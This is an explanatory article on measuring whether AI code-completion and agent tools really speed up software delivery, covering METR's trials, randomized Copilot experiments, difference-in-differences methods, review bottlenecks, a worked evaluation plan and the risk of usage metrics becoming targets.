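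Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The measured times were 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Specialists in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and specialists in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The 19% comes from times that the developers recorded themselves, but screen recordings support those times. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own times and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers also predicted reasonably well how long each task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They knew roughly how long their work took, but misjudged how long it would have taken under the other condition. Survey answers about how long yesterday's task took are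 therefore more reliable than answers about how much time the tool saved.

Most developers in METR's trial used Cursor. When AI was allowed, they used its agent in 55% of tasks, its chat in 48%, and AI completion in the vast majority. When AI wasn't allowed, METR banned completion too. The trial measured the effect of these tools together, so it doesn't show whether completion alone speeds developers up or slows them down. It is better evidence about how reliable developers' estimates are, although they may judge a quick inline suggestion more accurately than a long session with an agent.

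Usage records would not have shown the slowdown either. Developers accepted somewhat under 44% of Cursor's output, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the tool was useful. But on tasks where AI was allowed, screen recordings showed developers spending about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that output and 4% waiting for it.

The slowdown may also be specific to these projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers knew the projects so well that an AI tool had little to add, and the tool lacked their unwritten knowledge of the code. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to most developers, and say that AI tools could bring large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

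One explanation for the mistaken estimates is that work with AI felt easier. Some developers said it took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% went on using Cursor after the trial. If people judge time partly by effort, easier work may seem to take less time. The developers would then have been reporting a real reduction in effort as a saving in time.

### Why METR distrusts its newer figures

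METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 and called them unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Trial | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
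| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer figures suggest a gain in speed, but both margins of error include no change. METR believes the true gain was probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that benefited most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

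Withholding tasks from a trial can change its result considerably. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, five would take 90 minutes each and five would take 50, a saving of 30% overall. If the developer submits only the first five for fear of having to do the others without AI, the measured saving will be 10%.

Other problems affected the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. This is rarely a problem with code completion, because suggestions appear within about a second. Developers might also be more willing to give up completion for a few tasks than to give up agents, but METR didn't test this.

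*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a gain in speed of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. If that difference isn't due to chance, developers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

These results concern the tools of 2025, and models and agents have improved a great deal since. The selection problems in the second trial affect its measurements, and so any comparison of them with developers' beliefs. The evidence that developers overestimate their speed in real work therefore still comes mainly from the original 16 developers. In May 2026, METR knew of no other field experiment that had collected both estimates and measurements from the same people on the same scale.

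### Finding out why the sources disagree

When usage records conflict with what developers say, a team should rule out simpler explanations before concluding that the developers are wrong, because those explanations are common and easier to check.

| Possible reason | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | Satisfied users answer the survey, while the records cover everyone | Recalculate both results for people who appear in both sources |
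| Different periods | The survey asks about the past three months, and the chart shows last week | Limit the records to the period in the question |
| Different things measured | Developers report less effort, while the records count accepted characters | Ask a question that matches the record, such as how much accepted code they deleted yesterday |
| Faulty records | The software logs one key press as two acceptances | Watch a few developers work, with their permission, and compare what happened with the log |
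| Mistaken perception | Developers feel faster but take longer | Time similar tasks with and without the tool, choosing at random which get it |

If the usage records and survey answers agree once the team looks only at developers who appear in both, the disagreement came from who answered the survey. If they still disagree, the team can check whether they cover the same period. Suppose 70% of developers say suggestions have improved over the past three months, but the acceptance rate has just fallen. If the fall began with an update last week, both results are accurate, and the team has found a problem with the update.

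A small change in what a question measures can produce a large gap between answers from the same people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about all their AI tools in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected the value figure to be lower because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a polished dashboard that isn't urgently needed. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from representative, but that matters less when comparing answers from the same respondents.

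Records can also overstate a benefit more than people do. In another study, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 agent sessions would have taken without AI, then compared this with the time seven of its staff had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. When several of the staff estimated their own gains for a few days, every estimate was lower than the one calculated from the sessions.

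The staff's lower estimates were probably closer to the truth. The sessions included only work for which people had chosen to use AI, and the language model usually gave longer times than people did when both estimated the same work. Even an accurate figure would not apply to the whole day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, a speedup of 2.5 times. A completion tool's records are similarly limited because they don't cover the hours a developer spends away from the editor.

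If the other checks don't explain the gap, developers' perceptions may be mistaken, but only a timed comparison can confirm this. There is no standard correction for survey answers because the direction of the error varies. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which developers wrote a simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster, and participants underestimated the gain. In the controlled sessions at SAP, Brandebusemeyer found that perceived workload broadly matched the recordings. Subtracting METR's 39 percentage points from every survey result would therefore make some results less accurate.

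Telling people about the problem may not solve it either. METR's own employees, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. Without measurements of their work, METR can't tell whether they were more realistic or had overcorrected.

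## Testing whether the tool changes what gets delivered

Developers can accept many suggestions, like the tool and feel faster without delivering more software. To find out whether they deliver more, a team has to estimate what the same developers would have delivered without the tool. Nobody can observe that, so the team needs a comparison to approximate it.

### Why heavy users make a poor comparison

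Developers who use a tool a lot may deliver more than their colleagues for reasons unrelated to the tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that was adopting AI tools. Even before they adopted the tools, the early adopters produced more pull requests than other developers, by nearly two standard deviations. A manager who compared users with non-users would have credited the tools with that existing difference.

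Comparing heavy users with light users can also understate the tool's effect. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarises a study of about 160,000 developers on GitHub, in which less experienced programmers used AI the most but experienced ones made the productivity gains. If a company's less experienced programmers also use the tool most, heavy users might deliver less than light users even if the tool helped everyone who used it.

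Comparing each developer's weeks of heavy tool use with their weeks of light use removes the differences between developers, but not those between weeks. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found that Microsoft engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use one. But an engineer who spends a week on holiday or in planning meetings uses no agent and merges little, so the 50% probably overstates the agent's effect. The problem is worse for code completion because it offers suggestions only while someone is editing code, so the number of accepted suggestions rises with the amount of coding even if the suggestions save no time.

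Approval doesn't settle the matter either, since the developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Choosing at random who gets the tool

In an A/B test of the whole tool, the company randomly chooses which developers get it. If there are enough developers, the two groups will be similar in experience, workload and enthusiasm, so a later difference between them that is too large to be chance is due to the tool. The analysis has to include everyone who was offered the tool, even those who never opened it. Dropping them would mean comparing willing users with a group that includes both willing and unwilling people.

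This comparison gives the effect of having access to the tool. If few people take up the offer, that can be much smaller than the effect of using it:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ difference in the share of developers using the tool

Suppose developers with access to the tool merge 4% more pull requests than those without, half of those with access use it, and nobody in the other group does. The effect on users is then 4% ÷ 0.5, or 8%, assuming that access changed nothing for people who didn't use the tool. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the margin of error. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the 4%, while a developer deciding whether to try the tool would care more about the 8%.

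A staged rollout like Meta's can provide such a comparison and still give everyone the tool eventually, as long as the company chooses at random who starts first. The comparison ends when the last group starts, so the stages have to be long enough for the outcome to change.

Assigning the tool to whole teams is usually better than assigning it to individuals, because colleagues review each other's code. If half a team gets the tool and submits more pull requests, the other half may spend more time reviewing and finish less of their own work. The gap between the two halves would then exaggerate the tool's benefit.

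### Difference-in-differences

Often the company has already let managers or developers choose when to start. Difference-in-differences is a way to use such data. It takes the change among those who started using the tool and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group:

effect = (users after − users before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

In this invented example, some teams start using a completion tool in March while others are still waiting for it. The figures are pull requests per developer per month.

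| Teams | January–February | March–April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started in March | 10 | 13 | +3 |
| Still waiting | 8 | 9.6 | +1.6 |

Comparing the two groups in March and April suggests that the tool raised output by 35% (13 pull requests per month against 9.6). Comparing the first group with its own past suggests 30% (13 against 10). But the waiting teams also improved, by 1.6 pull requests per month, perhaps because a deadline was approaching. Difference-in-differences subtracts that increase from the first group's increase of 3, which leaves 1.4 extra pull requests per month. This is 12% more than the 11.6 that the first group would have reached with the same increase as the waiting teams.

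The answer depends on whether "the same increase" means the same amount or the same percentage. The waiting teams' figure rose by 20%. If the first group's had also risen by 20%, it would have reached 12, and the tool's effect would be only 8%. The two estimates differ whenever the groups start from different levels, so the analyst should choose a method before seeing the results.

Both versions depend on parallel trends, the assumption that the two groups would have changed in the same way if neither had started using the tool. A team can check whether the groups changed in similar ways in earlier months, but not what would have happened afterwards without the tool. If managers asked for the tool because a large new project was starting in March, the calculation would count the project's extra pull requests as an effect of the tool.

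Comparisons can also mislead when teams start using the tool at different times. Suppose the March teams are still getting better with the tool in June, when a second group starts. Using the March teams as the comparison for the June teams would subtract some of the tool's effect from the estimate. Newer methods avoid this by comparing each group only with teams that haven't started yet.

### Early trials of code completion

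The Google trial that Murali and colleagues mention was one of the first large comparisons. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reports that the trial lasted three months and that the 6% reduction in time between builds and tests applied to developers with single-line completion. The result met a 90% confidence level, which is looser than the usual 95%, and the post doesn't explain how Google chose the control group. Google later removed the claim that developers also switched context less often, because it could not confirm the difference statistically.

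Completion supplied only about 3% of new code at the time, so less typing is unlikely to explain a 6% reduction in the time between builds. Developers may have spent less time looking things up, or started building and testing in smaller steps. If a change took 20 rounds of 10 minutes before the tool and 22 rounds of 9.4 minutes with it, each round would be 6% shorter but the change would take about seven minutes longer. Time between builds doesn't measure whether work was finished sooner, because it leaves out the number of rounds.

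A later Google trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 engineers on one complete task. Using three AI features reduced the time by about 21%, though the margin of error was wide. Finishing an assigned task faster also doesn't show that a company delivers more.

The best evidence on delivery comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025). It analyses three experiments in which companies randomly gave some developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, then mainly a completion tool. The outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

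| Company | Developers | Experiment | Increase for users | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022–April 2023 | 27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | July–December 2023 | 17.9% | 18.7 |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September–October 2023 | 54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | 4,867 | | 26.1% | 10.3 |

(The combined analysis has fewer people because the researchers excluded some, such as those who had changed organisation.)

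The combined margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%, so a gain is likely but its size is very uncertain. Of the three experiments, only Microsoft's shows a clear effect on its own. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* adds a warning to its abstract that results vary across the experiments. Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 completed pull requests a week before the trial, so a 27% increase means roughly one more per month.

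These percentages are the effects of using the tool, not just having access to it. In the first months at Microsoft and Accenture, access alone raised pull requests by an estimated 4.7%, with a standard error of 3.6, so the increase could be due to chance. One reason for the weak result is that few developers took up the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and 42.5% had done so only after two reminders in February 2023. By April, developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the experiment early. Use had differed widely between the two groups for only a few weeks, and Cui and colleagues gave the most weight to weeks like these.

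Pull requests also vary widely from week to week. In about 63% of weeks, a Microsoft developer completed none. With about 1,800 developers, the standard error was 3.6 points, so the experiment could reliably detect an effect of access only if it was around 10% or more. With 200 similar developers, a company could reliably detect only an effect of about 30% or more. Finding no significant effect in an experiment of that size therefore doesn't show that the tool is useless.

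The study also shows that an observational comparison can give different results from an experiment on the same developers. Difference-in-differences based on when developers chose to adopt Copilot estimated an increase of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture, while random assignment gave 27% and 18%. The experiments are too imprecise to establish how much of the difference is bias, and the two methods average over slightly different groups of users. But a team that relied only on adoption timing could have greatly underestimated the effect at Microsoft and greatly overestimated it at Accenture.

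The number of pull requests doesn't measure their size or quality. Cui and colleagues had some measures of quality, but these also gave mixed results. At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, and other measures showed no clear harm. At Accenture, developers built their code 92% more often, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, perhaps because developers were running builds to test suggestions they had accepted.

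Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including this experiment would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

### From lines of code to releases

A completed pull request is closer to delivery than an accepted suggestion, but users benefit only when the software is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both completed pull requests and releases, along with several earlier stages. To study code completion, they compared developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, when completion was its only AI feature, with developers who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier period because developers working at the same time might have been using AI privately.

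The table shows the estimated increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged, numbered version of the software. The last column covers agents that the developer supervises as they work.

| Outcome | Code completion | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
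| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

For both kinds of tool, the increase is far smaller at the end of the process than at the start. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains. Suppose a feature takes two days to write and eight days to plan, review and release. If a tool halves the writing time and changes nothing else, the feature takes nine days instead of ten, and even a tool that wrote the code instantly would only reduce the total to eight.

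Demirer and colleagues were mainly concerned that people often subscribe to a tool just before a busy period. They chose comparison developers who had opened a pull request on the matching date, and then applied the same method to two products without AI. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, made 23% more commits in the long run. The estimate for GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, was 14%, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect.

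They argue that even if all of Docker's 23% were bias, the effect of AI would still be large. This argument is strong for agents, which showed a 109% increase, but much weaker for completion. Subtracting 23 points from completion's 36% would leave 13%, though the right correction is probably smaller because Docker may itself help developers. The 10% increase in releases is also uncertain. It comes from about 3,500 developers who had released something in the weeks before adopting, and the margin of error puts it between about 2% and 18%.

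The percentages give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although their combined output rises by only 11%. The weighting matters for code completion because the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 85% and the most active quarter by 21%. A company whose developers all commit often should expect an increase closer to 21%.

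According to the study, its results for completion agree with those of Cui and colleagues, but the patterns differ slightly. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, commits rose by 14% and pull requests by 26%, so the gain did not shrink from commits to pull requests. The margins of error are wide enough that this may be due to chance.

Release counts don't measure whether anyone wants the software, and the data cover only public projects, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, as agents were spreading, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The headline of LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) is overstated, because the study it reports found 20% more releases among developers who used supervised agents.

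### Results across whole companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied companies instead of individuals. It applied difference-in-differences to records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, using the dates when firms adopted AI assistants (completion and chat) or agents.

After assistants were adopted, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was clearly more than chance. The increases were larger after agents were adopted, at 30% for lines of code, 20% for commits and 23% for pull requests. Neither kind of tool clearly increased the number of issues resolved, meaning tasks in a firm's tracking system whose code had gone into use. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12% but not one of 10%, so this result doesn't contradict the finding of more releases.

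The 5% for assistants is close to the 4.7% that Cui and colleagues found for access to Copilot, and both figures include people who never used the tool. Neither is precise, but for a company estimating what it will gain by buying licences, they are a better starting point than the 26%, unless it expects nearly everyone to use the tool.

The main threat to the result is that firms may adopt AI when they are growing or reorganising. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and trials delay adoption by different amounts for reasons unrelated to growth. This is plausible, but a firm in a hurry to expand might push approval through faster. Counting resolved issues doesn't measure how much work each one took, so the researchers also estimated how long each issue should take, and found no sign that issues had become larger.

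Murphy-Hill and colleagues' main analysis at Microsoft covers only agents. They took engineers who used a command-line agent in the week of 5 January 2026 and estimated how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without it. They used 15 months of earlier data to model how the adopters' output moved with that of engineers who never used such an agent, then predicted the adopters' later output from that of the non-users. Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an uncertainty range of 14.5% to 33.7%.

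As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues ran their method as if the agents had arrived in October 2025. They found a change of −1%, plus or minus about 10 points, so the method did not produce an effect where there should be none. This check doesn't rule out a cause particular to January. For example, engineers who try an agent in the first week may also be the ones starting new projects that month.

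Microsoft's engineers already had completion, chat and an agent in their editors, so the 24% gain is on top of whatever those tools provided and isn't an estimate of completion's effect. Counting merged pull requests also doesn't measure the value of the changes or any complexity they add, and the researchers work for a company that sells such tools.

### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

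In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told developers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The results are mostly about agents, because the main tools were Cursor, which includes both completion and an agent, and later Claude Code, which is an agent.

A dashboard would have shown pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. To find out how much of this rise was due to each developer's own use of AI, the researchers compared changes among adopters with changes among colleagues whose use had not changed in the same month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as their use accumulated. By April 2026, the initial and later gains together brought output to about 1.46 times the earlier level.

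The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time and could have come from better models, automated review or pressure to meet the target. The data can't separate these. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The larger part of the effect is attributed to accumulated use, but productive developers also accumulate use faster. Estimates that treated the effect as a single step ranged from 14% to 42%. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard.

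People ordered to raise one number also have a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers point out that none of this measures the value of the extra code.

Adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase may be due to chance. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Vibe Coding* that a difference of this kind could explain why the Copilot experiments found a 26% increase while METR found a slowdown on mature projects. The company's newer projects also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the reason for the larger gain.

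### What happened to code review

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

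The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is weaker evidence against a gradual one. Developers undo a change only if someone notices a fault and prefers removing the code to repairing it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find. If the number of pull requests rises, a flat share also means more reversals in total.

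Completion should strain reviewers much less. If it raises pull requests by 10% and the number of reviewers stays the same, each handles 10% more. A team testing a completion tool should still record how long reviews take and how many changes are merged without a human comment. Otherwise, if developers with the tool submit more while their colleagues' reviews become slower or less thorough, the team will see only the increase in pull requests.

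### Using interviews to explain a delay

At the company with the doubling target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, even when the pull requests compared had the same author and were of similar size. They drew about 9% more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. Chen and Stratton also found longer reviews and more comments after firms adopted agents, but in their data more pull requests needed revision too. The same delay may have different causes in different companies.

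Comments from developers suggest some causes to look for. In a survey that Murphy-Hill and colleagues used to interpret their results, one senior engineer described giving an agent a task and turning to reviews, design documents or meetings while it worked. Someone switching between tasks this way may be slow to answer a reviewer's question. Scientific American reports that researchers at Berkeley saw engineers helping colleagues finish incomplete solutions built with AI, which is another possible cause.

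A team could take ten slow pull requests and ten of ordinary speed, and ask the author and reviewer of each what happened during the longest gap. If reviewers were waiting for authors to reply, adding reviewers would not help much. If reviewers had trouble following long blocks of suggested code, the team could ask for smaller changes and then check the records to see whether reviews became faster. A sample this small can be enough to find a cause that the records don't capture.

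Usage data and developer feedback can't show how much the tool changed delivery. An MIT Sloan article quotes one of the school's economists, who has heard that developers now do in minutes what used to take a whole day. The research it covers found only 30% more releases from all the AI tools combined. Both can be true because writing code faster doesn't shorten the later steps.

Developers also see only their own part of the work. A developer who finishes a change in an hour may not know that two colleagues spent the afternoon reviewing it. In the Microsoft survey, one developer wrote "I complete more PRs per week", which would be true whether the increase was 5% or 50%. The 609 people who answered had attended an internal event about agents, so even a careful average of their estimates would not apply to engineers who did not attend.

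## Planning an evaluation and reaching a decision: a worked example

A hypothetical company has 400 developers in 40 teams of ten. It gives 20 randomly chosen teams a completion tool eight weeks before the other 20. After those eight weeks, it must decide whether to complete the rollout and whether next year's product plan may assume faster delivery. It writes down how it will decide before seeing the results, because people who have already seen them can usually find one that supports what they wanted.

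### Writing the plan

*Measuring Engineering Productivity*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, recommends that before measuring something, a team ask whether it could act on the result whichever way it came out. The invented company had planned to chart accepted characters per day, but it dropped the chart because nobody could name a figure that would make them do anything differently.

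The chapter then works from goals to signals to metrics. As DX summarises it, a signal is how people would know they had reached the goal, and a metric is a measurable stand-in for the signal. Here the goal is that customers get new features sooner, the signal is that teams finish more changes, and the metric is merged pull requests per developer per month. Writing down all three makes it easier to see that the metric could rise without customers getting features sooner, because a merged change can wait weeks for a release.

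The company plans the trial in this order.

1. Name the decision, the person who will make it and the date.
2. List the claims that bear on the decision.
3. Choose evidence for each claim and define every measure exactly.
4. Write down the result that would change the decision, and drop any measure that has none.
5. Calculate how small an effect the trial could detect.
6. Decide how to treat missing records and who may see data about individuals.
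7. Date the plan and circulate it before anyone gets the tool.

The third step depends on what each kind of evidence costs and what it can support.

| Evidence | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Main bias | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance records | Low once logging works | Days | Everyone who sees suggestions | The tool's own rules about when to show a suggestion | Developers take up suggestions; an update changed something |
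| Retention records | Moderate | Minutes to weeks | Accepted code the software can still find | Later edits that have nothing to do with the suggestion | Developers keep what they accept; one group has trouble |
| Survey | Low | Two or three weeks | People who answer | Who chooses to answer | What respondents think; a range for all users |
| Labelled comments | A few days' work for 100 | One or two weeks | People who write something | Strong opinions | A particular problem exists |
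| Interviews | High per person | Weeks | A handful of people | Who accepts the invitation | Why a problem arises |
| Delivery records, developers choose when to start | Moderate | Months | Everyone with records | Eager or busy people start first | Output changed at about the time of adoption |
| Delivery records, random assignment | High, because half the company waits | Months | Every team in the draw | Waiting teams using similar tools on their own | The tool changed output |

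*The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues) recommends using measures from at least three of the SPACE framework's five dimensions, including one measure based on people's own perceptions. Accepted suggestions and merged pull requests both measure activity, so counting commits as well would add little new information. The company adds a survey, comments and retention instead.

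| Claim | Evidence | Result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Developers find suggestions worth taking | Acceptance rate, for suggestions visible for at least 750 milliseconds | Below 15%: stop and find out why |
| Users want to keep the tool | Survey of all 200 users | Most respondents dissatisfied: cancel |
| Accepted code is worth keeping | Share of accepted text still there, letter for letter, after two weeks | One kind of team keeps less than half as much as the rest: repair first |
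| The tool has no serious fault | Survey comments, labelled by two people | Five or more developers report the same fault: repair first |
| Teams deliver more | Merged pull requests, compared with the waiting teams | Whole 95% interval below zero: cancel. Whole interval above zero: claim a gain. Otherwise: claim nothing |

Another company could reasonably choose different thresholds, as long as it chose them before seeing the results. The company also states in its plan which kinds of team it will compare on retention. Five of the 20 teams with the tool work mostly in the company's own libraries, which are not in the training data of a model trained on public code.

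The fifth step produces a disappointing answer. The company assigned whole teams, so it has 40 units to compare and not 400. In past data, the change in a team's average from one eight-week period to the next had a standard deviation of about 0.95 pull requests. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of 20 teams is therefore about

2 × 0.95 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 0.6

For the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the effect must be about 1.4 times that margin, or 0.84 pull requests a month, which is roughly 10% of the usual output. The studies of companies that gave developers access to completion found increases of about 5%, and this trial would have less than a one in three chance of detecting a gain that large. The company goes ahead because the trial can still answer the other questions, but it knows from the start that the result on delivery will most likely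 be unclear.

### The results after eight weeks

Users accepted 30% of suggestions, twice the plan's minimum. Of the 200 people with the tool, 70 answered the survey and 57 of those (81%) were satisfied. As in the earlier example, the share of all users who are satisfied could therefore be anywhere from 28.5% to 93.5%, depending on the 130 who didn't answer. These results give the company no reason to cancel.

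| Merged pull requests per developer per month | Before | During the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the tool | 8.0 | 8.8 | +0.8 |
| Teams still waiting | 8.0 | 8.4 | +0.4 |

Difference-in-differences gives an estimated gain of 0.4 pull requests, or just under 5% of the waiting teams' 8.4. The 10% increase in the first row overstates the tool's effect because half of it also occurred in teams without the tool. The 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 1.0, so although a gain of about 5% fits the data best, the data are also compatible with anything from a 2% loss to a 12% gain. If the vendor had promised a 25% gain, the company could reject that claim for these teams and these eight weeks.

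Fifty of the survey respondents also left one comment each. Eighteen reported that the tool suggested wrong names for the company's internal functions, and 14 of those 18 work in the five teams that use internal libraries most. Those teams may simply have written more comments, so the company needs to compare rates. Wrong names are mentioned in 14 of the 20 comments from those teams (70%), compared with 4 of the other 30 (13%).

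Retention shows the same pattern. The five teams kept 11% of accepted text, and the rest kept 24%. Both figures are low because the rule is strict and two weeks is a long time. If a developer corrects one name in a line, only that name is removed from the count. If the five teams accepted a quarter of all the text, the company-wide average was about 21%, which would not have revealed a problem.

### From the results to a decision

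The analyst first checks whether the gap in retention is real. Jaspan, who wrote Google's chapter, advises that when survey answers and logs disagree, the logs are probably wrong. I would not apply that to questions about speed, where the developers in METR's study were mistaken about their own work, but it is a sensible starting point for retention, which is easy to mismeasure. For example, an automatic code formatter that changes spacing would make untouched code look edited, so the analyst checks that all 20 teams use the same formatter.

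The next step is to confirm the cause. Wrong function names would explain both the comments and the deletions, and because these two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, their agreement supports that explanation. But teams that work in internal libraries may rewrite their code more often for other reasons. In an afternoon, an engineer can check 40 accepted suggestions that the five teams later changed and count how many named a function that doesn't exist. If only three did, fixing function names would not solve the main problem.

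Suppose the check finds wrong names in most of them. The plan then requires a repair before the rollout continues, because both the retention threshold and the comments threshold have been crossed. The company changes the tool so that it looks up the company's own functions while preparing a suggestion. To test this repair, the company gives the new version to a random half of the 50 developers in those teams for two weeks and compares their retention with the other half's. Assigning individuals is acceptable here because correct names in one person's editor have little effect on a colleague's.

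The delivery result doesn't show whether the tool helped or hurt, so the company keeps the other 20 teams waiting for another 16 weeks after the repair. It treats that period as a new trial because the tool had a fault during the first eight weeks that has since been fixed. Doubling the number of weeks would reduce the margin of error to about 0.4 at best, so a true gain of 0.4 could still be inconclusive. The company should tell the waiting teams this before asking them to wait longer.

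Waiting for the longer trial is reasonable because the current interval includes a loss of 0.2 pull requests. If pull requests are a fair measure of the work, a loss of that size would cost nearly ten times as much as the licence. A comparison group is also hard to recover once everyone has the tool. However, a company that insisted on proof of break-even would wait forever. If a licence costs $30 a month and a developer costs $12,000, the tool pays for itself by raising output by 0.25%, or 0.02 pull requests, and no trial of 400 people could detect that. If the longer trial is unclear too, the company can still buy the tool because developers like it and keep the code it writes, and leave faster delivery out of the product plan.

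The decision is to repair the tool's access to internal code, extend the trial, and make no claim about productivity yet.

### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose the company, whose acceptance rate is 30%, orders every team to reach 40%. Developers could comply by pressing Tab on ten more of every hundred suggestions and deleting the text at once, which would leave the project's code unchanged. Retention would then fall from 24% to 18%, because the same amount of kept text would be divided by a third more accepted text. If the company also ordered teams to raise retention, it could no longer rely on that measure to detect the problem, since developers could leave poor code in place until the two weeks were over.

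DX's *Google's principles for measuring developer productivity* gives the same warning about setting targets for a single aspect of productivity, such as speed, and says that sets of measures that capture trade-offs are less vulnerable. Kent Beck, a programmer with 40 years' experience, and his co-author describe organisations that wanted to know how things were going but ended up knowing less because they tied money and status to the scores.

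A measure can become a target without anyone declaring it one, as happened at Amazon in 2026 with tokens, the units in which AI companies measure use. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that employees ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of token use. Amazon had told them the figures would not affect performance reviews, but several thought managers were watching anyway.

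The leaderboard closed on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald, and Amazon replaced it with a count of AI-assisted code that ships. This count is closer to what customers receive, though a team could still raise it by shipping in smaller pieces. In October, Amazon told staff in new engineering guidelines that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

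Rewarding use has some merit. Roytburg quotes Gil Luria, a technology analyst who was worried by Amazon's leaderboard but also thinks that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. A company may decide that rewards are worthwhile, but its usage figures will then no longer be evidence that developers find the tool useful, so it should collect that evidence before introducing them.

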